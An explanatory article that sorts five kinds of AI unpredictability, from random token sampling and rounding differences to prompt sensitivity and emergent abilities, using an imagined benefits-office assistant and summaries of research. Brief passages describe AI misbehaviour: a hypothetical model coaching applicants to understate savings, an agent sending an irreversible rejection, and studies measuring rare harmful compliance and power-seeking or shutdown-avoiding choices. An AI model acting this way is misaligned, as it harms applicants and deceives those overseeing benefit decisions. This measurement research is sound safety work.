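# Five meanings of "unpredictable" in debates about AI policy and safety

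## What it means to call an AI system unpredictable

Lawmakers, weapons negotiators, judges and journalists all describe artificial intelligence as unpredictable, but they mean at least five different things. A system may answer the same request in different ways because it picks its words partly at random. Its answers may also differ because computers do not always round numbers in the same order. It may change its answer when a user rewords a question. It may encounter a situation unlike anything in its training. A new version may have an ability that nobody expected. These problems have separate causes, and fixing one often does nothing to fix the others.

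An imaginary benefits office makes the differences easier to see. The office has an AI assistant on its website. Applicants describe their household, income and savings in their own words, and the assistant tells them whether they qualify for support. One applicant is a part-time cleaner who looks after her mother. In a real case, a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count it among several systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use.

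### From training to an answer

The assistant runs on a language model, which is essentially a very large formula. It takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long.

The adjustable numbers in the formula are called weights, and large models have billions of them. Training sets their values. Developers start with random weights, feed in text, compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shift each weight slightly to make that token more likely. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. During post-training, they adjust the same weights further, for instance with example answers, human ratings or tasks whose results a computer can check. Developers increasingly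 look to this later stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report. Once a model is in service, its weights normally stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

The model runs on the provider's servers. The prompt is all the text it receives, including the cleaner's message, the office's standing instructions, anything earlier in the conversation and perhaps some passages from the benefit rules. From the prompt and the weights, the model computes a raw score for each token. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, gives the example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0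 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 0.64 for looking up the order, 0.20 for escalating the case, 0.14 for asking a question and 0.02 for denying the request.

A program then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The calculation repeats for the next token, so an early draw affects everything after it. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-token continuations.

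The whole process fits on two lines:

```
weights = Train(data, size, training seed)
answer  = Draw(probabilities computed from weights and prompt, with rounding; random numbers)
```

"Size" is the number of weights. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

Sampling variation comes from the random numbers at the end of the second line. The cleaner sends the same message twice, the random numbers differ, and she reads in the morning that she qualifies and after lunch that she does not. Even if the office turns off the random draw, so that the program always picks the most likely token, numerical nondeterminism can remain. The servers round their intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on which other users' requests they are handling at the same time. The differences are tiny, but they can change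 which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

Prompt sensitivity means that a model's output can change with the wording of the prompt. "I look after my mother" and "I am my mother's carer" may mean the same to a caseworker, but they consist of different tokens, so the model may produce a different verdict for each. This can happen without randomness or rounding, and each wording could still produce the same verdict every time.

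The chain has no separate term for out-of-distribution behaviour, because this behaviour depends on how the prompt in the second line relates to the data in the first. The prompt may concern a case missing from the data, such as a savings limit that the government changed last month or an applicant who is paid partly in goods. The formula still returns probabilities, as it does for any text, but nobody has checked how accurate they are in such cases.

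Capability emergence belongs to the first line, and people can detect it only by comparing models from two training runs. Suppose the office's supplier trains a larger model and replaces the old one with it. The new assistant can coach applicants to describe their savings in a way that puts them under the limit. The old assistant could not do this, and the supplier had not forecast that the new one would be able to. Rerunning the old model any number of times would not have revealed the new ability.

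### Who predicts, what, and from which knowledge

"Predictable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who is predicting, what they are trying to predict, and what they know.

At the benefits office, the manager might want to predict the answer that the cleaner will get this afternoon, the spread of answers, such as the share of applicants whom the assistant will wrongly advise this year, or an ability of next year's model. Being able to predict one of these may not help with the others. If the manager tests the assistant on a thousand representative cases and finds errors in 10 per cent of them, the true error rate is probably within about two percentage points of that, as long as future applicants resemble the test cases. The manager can then forecast the year's error rate fairly well, but still can't tell whether the cleaner's answer will be wrong or what the next model will be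 able to do.

Everyday speech tends to equate "unpredictable" with "random", and some theorists have defended a careful version of that view. Eagle (2005) states the thesis in his title, *Randomness is unpredictability*. Calude and Longo, in *Classical, Quantum and Biological Randomness as Relative Unpredictability*, define randomness as unpredictability "with respect to an intended theory and measurement". That qualification matters, as two familiar objects show.

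The first example is a die. Nobody can predict the next roll, but 6,000 rolls will almost certainly include between 900 and 1,100 sixes. Casinos and insurers rely on this kind of predictability. The second is a hash function, a short public recipe that turns any file into a fixed-length string of characters, which programmers use to check that a file has not changed. It contains no randomness, so the same file always yields the same string. But changing one comma produces a string that looks unrelated to the old one, and for a well-designed hash, nobody knows how to find the new string without running the recipe. That takes a moment on a laptop but requires the file, so anyone without it can only guess.

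An office that uses a language model to answer applicants' questions can forecast the spread of its answers, as a casino forecasts dice. The office can also find out the exact answer to a question by testing it in advance, if random sampling is turned off and numerical rounding is controlled. But the test only covers that exact wording, and the next applicant will phrase the question differently.

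People have linked determinism to prediction since at least the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Human forecasters don't have that knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that for finite agents in the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". That is a little strong as advice to engineers, since removing the randomness from a program does help people predict what it will do, but only if they can run it beforehand.

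How much the choice of predictor matters is partly an empirical question. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasts by people, by the AI system itself and by a separate statistical model, and gathers evidence on each. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, ordinary people estimated the probability that an AI would answer a question correctly. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was about 0.25, the same as if they had said "50 per cent" every time. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a human, so one mistake on an easy-looking question greatly reduced their trust, while one success on a hard question inflated it.

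A separate statistical model used more information. Researchers trained it on the past results of 15 language models and rated each question by how heavily it drew on 18 kinds of ability. Given one question that a language model got right and one that it got wrong, the statistical model rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of the time on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Chance would give 50 per cent. The two results use different measures and different tests, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly, but given both, it would be odd to call these language models simply "predictable" or "unpredictable".

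### Deterministic, reproducible, opaque

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same inputs and conditions. It is reproducible if someone with the records and equipment can run it again and get the same result. Systems often have both properties, but they can have one without the other.

An answer that came from a random draw can be reproducible. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic algorithm, so a log of the algorithm's starting state is enough to repeat the draws. Hydari and Iqbal prove that two copies of a model produce the same output if they have the same weights, text and random-number generator state, and round numbers the same way. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same token and add it to the text, so they are still identical when the next step begins. Even a fully deterministic assistant stops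 being reproducible once the office loses the prompt or the supplier deletes the old weights.

A tribunal that hears the cleaner's appeal needs reproducibility to rerun the decision. The cleaner is deciding whether to take on extra hours and needs to know what the assistant will tell her if she does. Even a flawless record of last month's answers may not help her predict that answer.

Opacity is a separate property, the difficulty of explaining from a system's inner workings why it gave an output. Anyone can follow each step of the hash function's published recipe, yet its output still can't be guessed. Conversely, Zhou and colleagues point out that passengers who don't understand a self-driving car's software can still judge from the weather and the road whether it will get them there safely. Predictions have to be made before an output exists, whereas explanations mostly come afterwards.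 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) also distinguishes these ideas, with a clause on predictability and separate clauses on explainability, transparency, robustness and reliability.

### Earlier attempts to sort the meanings

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variability of AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as write text, by the layer at which it enters. From the inside out, the layers are the draw of tokens, the model's computation on shared servers, the assembly of the prompt from retrieved documents and stored memory, the software that turns the model's text into an action, the responses of databases and other tools, and the consequences for the organisation. For each layer, they ask what could stop it from varying. Fixing the random numbers can stop the token draw from varying, but it cannot stop a database from changing overnight. If the benefits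 assistant looks up the cleaner's wages and her employer has just corrected them, she may get a new answer for a good reason, because the corrected wages make a different prompt in the two-line chain.

This account suits a technician who wants to know why the same request produced a different result on another day. It leaves out emergence and generalization, which is how a model handles cases beyond those it learned from. The office could freeze every layer and still not know how the assistant will treat a new kind of applicant. The layers also cannot include the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

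Zhou and colleagues start from the other end. They define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety, for present and future AI systems in their setting. Their concern is whether the answer will be right or the journey safe. They do not ask anyone to foresee the exact words or each turn of the wheel, and they note that people often use AI precisely because they want something they could not have foreseen. In slightly simplified notation, they measure unpredictability like this:

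```
Q = minimum, over all forecasters f in a family F, of the average of S( f(V | i, s, u), v )
```

Here *i* is the request, *s* the system and *u* the user, which together represent the information forecasters can use. *V* is the outcome they predict, *v* is what actually happened, and *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts, such as the Brier score. *F* is the family of forecasters, defined by who predicts and with what resources. *Q* is the average penalty of the best forecaster in *F*.

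To separate predictability from quality, they compare four programs that route consumer complaints to one of five departments. A router that is always right and one that is always wrong are both 100 per cent predictable. They rate a router that picks departments at random as 20 per cent accurate and 20 per cent predictable, and one that always picks the same department as 15 per cent accurate and 70 per cent predictable.

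The predictability figures for those last two routers don't fit the accompanying definition, which is how often the best forecaster correctly predicts whether the router routes a complaint correctly. A forecaster who says "wrong" every time is already correct 80 per cent of the time about the random router and 85 per cent of the time about the constant one. The underlying point still holds, though. Reading the complaint can improve a forecast about the constant router but not one about the random router.

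The approach can be useful even when a system is far from perfect. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small forecasting model predicted which data-formatting tasks versions of the language model GPT-3 would fail. Rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. A benefits office could use such a forecast to send cases the system would almost certainly get wrong straight to a caseworker. But *Q* cannot identify the cause of a high value, which might be the random draw, applicants' wording or unfamiliar cases, and the office would need to respond differently to each.

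Rabanser and colleagues would resist separating the meanings of "unpredictable" this finely. They complain that researchers treat prompt sensitivity and rounding differences as isolated curiosities when both are symptoms of the same lack of reliability. They divide the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and use "predictability" more narrowly than Zhou and colleagues do, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its success. After testing 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

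That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether an agent is fit for use, but less helpful to someone who has to fix it. The paper's discussion mentions prompt sensitivity under consistency, while its measurements count it under robustness. An office that paid for perfectly repeatable answers would want to know whether it had bought consistency or robustness.

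## Variation from random choice of words

Sampling variation is the only one of the five kinds of unpredictability that developers add on purpose. When the cleaner reads in the morning that she qualifies and after lunch that she does not, the model may have computed the same probabilities both times. The difference would then come from the decoder, a short program that uses those probabilities to choose each token randomly.

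### One draw, step by step

Suppose the assistant has written "On these figures, you" and only three tokens are in the running, "qualify", "may" and "cannot", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The decoder converts the scores to probabilities with the calculation described earlier, called softmax, but first divides each score by the temperature, *T*:

```
probability of token i = exp(score_i / T) / (sum of exp(score_j / T) over all tokens j)
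```

At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At any given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so a token that scores one point above another is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5.

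The decoder then lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "qualify" covers the interval from 0 to 0.67, "may" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "cannot" covers the rest. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks the token whose interval contains it. If the number is 0.70, the decoder picks "may". At temperature 0.5, it would have picked "qualify" for the same number, because the interval for "qualify" then extends to 0.87.

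Fixing the seed, the starting value of the random-number algorithm, repeats the draws only if everything before them is also identical. Hydari and Iqbal note that some companies that sell access to models offer a seed setting but promise only their best effort, because their servers and software can change. A fixed seed also doesn't make answers more accurate. If the draw produces a wrong answer, repeating it gives the same wrong answer each time.

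Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Software usually treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, since the formula would require dividing by zero. Rounding in the computation can still make answers differ. The top-scoring token may also be wrong. If the cleaner does not qualify, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the wrong answer, "qualify", from 67 to 87 per cent, and greedy decoding raises it to 100.

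Developers can also keep the random draw but exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With *p* at 0.9, "qualify" and "may" together reach 0.91, so "cannot" is dropped and the other two have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. The cutoff matters more with a realistic vocabulary. If 100,000 unsuitable tokens each had a one-in-a-million chance, a decoder without a cutoff would pick one of them about once in every ten draws.

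### Why developers keep the randomness

If a benefits office uses greedy decoding, its model always picks the most likely next token, but this does not always produce the most likely sentence. For example, if one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another opening word has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, greedy decoding picks the first and produces a sentence with a probability of 0.30, although the other sentence had 0.36. Greedy decoding also tends to produce repetitive text. Hydari and Iqbal trace top-p sampling to Holtzman and colleagues (2020), who proposed it to avoid both this repetition and the long tail of very unlikely words.

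Variety is also useful when somebody can check the results. A model that solves a programming problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A test suite can then identify a working program. Under greedy decoding, all 20 attempts would produce the same program, apart from rounding effects.

Many customers can no longer set the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. An error message in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's user forum shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. The software company Braintrust tells its customers that GPT-5.1 and later accept a temperature setting only when customers switch off the model's reasoning. An office using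 one of these models might be unable to follow a procurement rule that said "set the temperature to zero".

### How small differences grow

Variation in a chatbot's wording is often harmless. But an agent acts on its own output, so one different token can change what it does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that, on one run, writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" and, on another, for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries have nearly identical text but can return different customers.

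Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same on a rerun if all the earlier steps did. The whole run then repeats with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A 10-step run would repeat about 90 per cent of the time. For a 100-step run to repeat that often, each step would have to repeat about 99.9 per cent of the time.

That calculation measures whether an agent repeats the same path, which is stricter than most users need. An agent may open two files in a different order and reach the same answer, or make a mistake, see an error message and correct it. But it may also send the cleaner a rejection letter at step 12, which no later step can undo. So it makes more sense to run the same task several times and count how often the outcome is right.

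If an agent solves a task in 90 per cent of single runs, and the runs are independent, it solves it in all of eight runs with probability 0.9<sup>8</sup>, about 43 per cent. This is a big drop from a number that most buyers would find reassuring. But an *average* score of 90 per cent doesn't imply it. Imagine two assistants that both get 90 per cent on a test of many cases:

| | Right on a single run, averaged over cases | Right on all eight runs, averaged over cases |
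|---|---|---|
| Assistant A has a 90 per cent chance on every case | 90% | 43% |
| Assistant B is always right on nine cases in ten and always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

A single run of the test can't distinguish the two assistants, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. If the office asks assistant A a yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 97 per cent of the time, and with nine runs about 99.9 per cent. Voting doesn't help with assistant B, because it gets the tenth case wrong on every run. If the tenth case is always a carer, the office has a discrimination problem even though B's answers are perfectly consistent.

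### What testing can forecast

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that randomness makes it hard to find stable traits in an AI agent, because the same request can produce contradictory outputs. This difficulty applies to single outputs, but the probabilities of different outputs can be quite stable as long as the model, prompt and settings stay fixed. This is why the manager could estimate an error rate from a thousand cases. Four thousand cases would halve the margin of error, to about one percentage point.

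Counting works much less well for rare events. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million replies. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one. If the model then writes 100 million replies for the public, about 100 of them will be harmful, even if nobody was careless.

A clean test record does set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

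```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Under the "rule of three", if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful replies in 100 million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

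All of this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the benefits office's staff write the test questions, they will write like caseworkers rather than applicants. Someone who wants to trick the assistant will look for requests that nobody tested. Running one question 10,000 times measures the failure rate only for that question.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Three million tests are expensive, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each one. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had one chance in a thousand of complying. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can compute it from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the model to write the sentence. They can therefore get a thousand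 probabilities from a thousand refused requests, some much higher than others.

The danger is mostly at the top of that list, and larger deployments contain more extreme requests. To estimate how extreme, they borrow from extreme value theory, the kind of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. They turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For the highest scores, theory suggests an approximately straight line:

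```
log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b
```

Here *s(n)* is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to much larger values of *n*.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 for each. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted how risky the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the typical error was larger, about a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time,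 against 34 per cent for the straight-line method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply during a deployment, which can be high even if no single request is very risky. If each of ten thousand requests has a one in ten thousand chance of producing a harmful reply, the combined chance is about 63 per cent. With 1,000 test requests, the straight-line forecasts of this combined risk missed by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

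Most of these experiments concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every paraphrase. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per request and checked each for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This method is closer to measuring what a regulator would want to know, but it takes far more computation because each request needs many replies. An outside auditor who can't see the model's token probabilities would have to use it.

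The method also worked on less hostile use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but for a failure that has never appeared in testing, it is far better than the rule of three gives. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while popular systems handle billions of requests. A straight line that fits up to 90,000 requests may not fit at a billion,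 and generating a billion requests to check would be too expensive.

### Whether chance variation shrinks as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make could be more random or less. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running models on the same questions, usually at least 30 times each, and splitting the error into two parts:

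```
error = bias² + variance
incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around the average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, assistants A and B from the table both have an average error of 0.1. Assistant A's bias is 0.1 on every case, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its incoherence is 0.9. Assistant B always gives the same answer to the same case, so its variance and incoherence are both 0. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a probability-based version of this split, and other versions gave similar results.

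Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because hard questions take more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, split at the median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

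The results for model size were less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, but the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

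Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise even as the variance falls. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the variance drops from 0.10 to 0.04. Hägele and colleagues write in their online summary that bias and variance both fall as models grow. Larger models therefore tend to make fewer chance errors, but the proportion of their remaining errors that is due to chance doesn't reliably fall.

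In the science and general-knowledge tests, each run's prompt contained a different random set of worked examples, so the measured variance reflects both the prompt and the random choice of words. To know how much a lower temperature would help, one would have to separate the two effects.

The study drew quick objections on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argued that incoherence had stayed flat or fallen with model size in most of the experiments. RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but hardly ever fail. In RobertM's view, incoherence in this sense is no reason to expect that a very capable system could not pursue harmful goals.

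Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He pointed out that two of its three main comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence. One is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models by their impressions, and the other is the imitation exercise. RobertM seems to be right that the evidence for actual language models is mixed. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the situation in the example with tiny errors would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a bad goal, which is important because the method measures error against a known target and can't detect that the target was wrong.

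Sohl-Dickstein considers the link with length the robust finding. Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts the correlation but disputes what it shows about models. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, whichever model produced them. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation is useful either way to an office that just wants to know when to expect inconsistent answers, but it is weaker evidence about how future models will fail.

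The variance may also combine several problems. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that much of it comes from agents losing track of an instruction that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure goes away, but reports no such experiment. If the guess is right, repeating the instruction might help more in a long benefits case than any change to the decoder.

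Averaging helps when errors are scattered. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. A benefits office could draft several answers and combine them before advising the cleaner, but it could not use this method to correct an agent that has already stopped her payments.

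## Variation from rounding in the computation

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still get different answers. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for programmers, warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of zero. The remaining variation comes from how computers round numbers and how providers share their machines among customers.

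### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. They round results that need more digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine kept only three digits. If it added 4 to 1,230, it would round 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and then round 1,238 to 1,240.

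Real machines keep more digits, but they have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company in 2025, gives an extreme example:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is too small to change such a large number. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. When He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in different orders, they got 102 slightly different totals.

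### From a busy server to a different word

Providers run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. To use them efficiently, a server processes a batch of users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. The batch size affects how the GPU divides up the work, even though the other users' words aren't normally part of the cleaner's calculation.

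Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If the cleaner's request is alone, the software splits her sum so that neither processor sits idle. If there are four requests, both processors have enough to do, and one of them adds up all her numbers in a row:

```
batch of one:   (a + b) + (c + d)
batch of four:  ((a + b) + c) + d
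```

The two totals may differ in the last digit, and this difference passes through the rest of the model and slightly shifts the final scores. Usually the top token is far enough ahead that the shift doesn't matter, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

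After that, the two runs are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. The first few hundred tokens were often identical, and some answers matched completely. But after the first differing token, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Why it isn't a race between processors

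According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that turn a prompt into token scores hardly ever depend on the order in which a GPU's processors finish. Some GPU programs do add up results as they arrive, in a random order, and this is a popular explanation for the variation. But when the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time, despite the rounding and the parallel processors. The result for a single row changed when the lab multiplied that row alone instead of together with 2,047 others.

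The explanation they reject appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues, though the paper's measurements don't depend on it. That explanation makes the variation sound like a basic fact about parallel hardware, but programmers can remove much of the variation by keeping the order of addition the same.

In one sense, the server is already deterministic. If every user sent the same requests again and the server grouped them in the same way, everyone would get the same answers. But the cleaner controls only her own message and can't see how busy the server is, so the system varies from her point of view, even though the engineers who run it can truthfully call it deterministic.

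### A thousand identical requests

To measure this effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while eight said "New York City". Both are true, but the two groups of answers diverged from that point.

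The researchers then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Deterministic software is slower because it can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

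### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences change how well models do. They ran four small models on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding, using 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also compared three number formats. The differences were largest for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. These are the results for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

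| Number format | Binary digits after the point | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | Standard deviation of answer length, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits, in common use) | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 23 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 9-point figure represents only about three problems. On MATH500, accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, although more than 90 per cent of the answers differed somewhere between setups. Many of those differences presumably didn't affect the final result, and others cancelled out.

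Using FP32 throughout takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. With this method, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers differed between setups. Extra precision makes rounding less likely to reverse a near-tie, but doesn't rule it out.

### Which words are vulnerable

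Comparing finished texts shows where two runs diverged but not how close other words came to changing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities instead. They ran exam questions 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions, on four models and four types of chip. Most probabilities hardly changed, and only about 1 per cent changed by five percentage points or more. The variation was mostly in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

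The raw scores varied by similar amounts for all tokens, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. If only two tokens are in the running and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount *d*, the probability *p* of the first changes like this:

```
change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × d

p = 0.50, d = 0.04:  change ≈ 0.01
p = 0.99, d = 0.04:  change ≈ 0.0004
```

Fu and colleagues suggest that one could therefore estimate the risk from a single run. The benefits office could flag an answer for a caseworker if "qualify" and "cannot" were nearly tied, without needing 50 runs. Fu and colleagues haven't tested how well this would work.

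Rounding also matters when words are drawn at random. In the earlier example, "qualify" covered the numbers from 0 to 0.67 and "may" came next. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.68 in a second run with the same seed, the random number 0.675 picks "qualify" instead of "may". Fu and colleagues expect substantial effects on text at temperatures above zero, but they measured only probabilities. Without a fixed seed, a shift of one percentage point would be hard to distinguish from the variation caused by the draw.

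No batch size seems to reliably prevent variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches when they changed the accompanying questions, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller batches when they changed the number of GPUs. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt got a different answer in a batch of 8 but the usual answer in batches of 32 and 128. Using a larger model may not reduce the variation either, as Fu and colleagues saw similar variation in Google models with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

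### How far providers can remove it

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models on servers, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for the other program's mode, still describes it as a beta feature.

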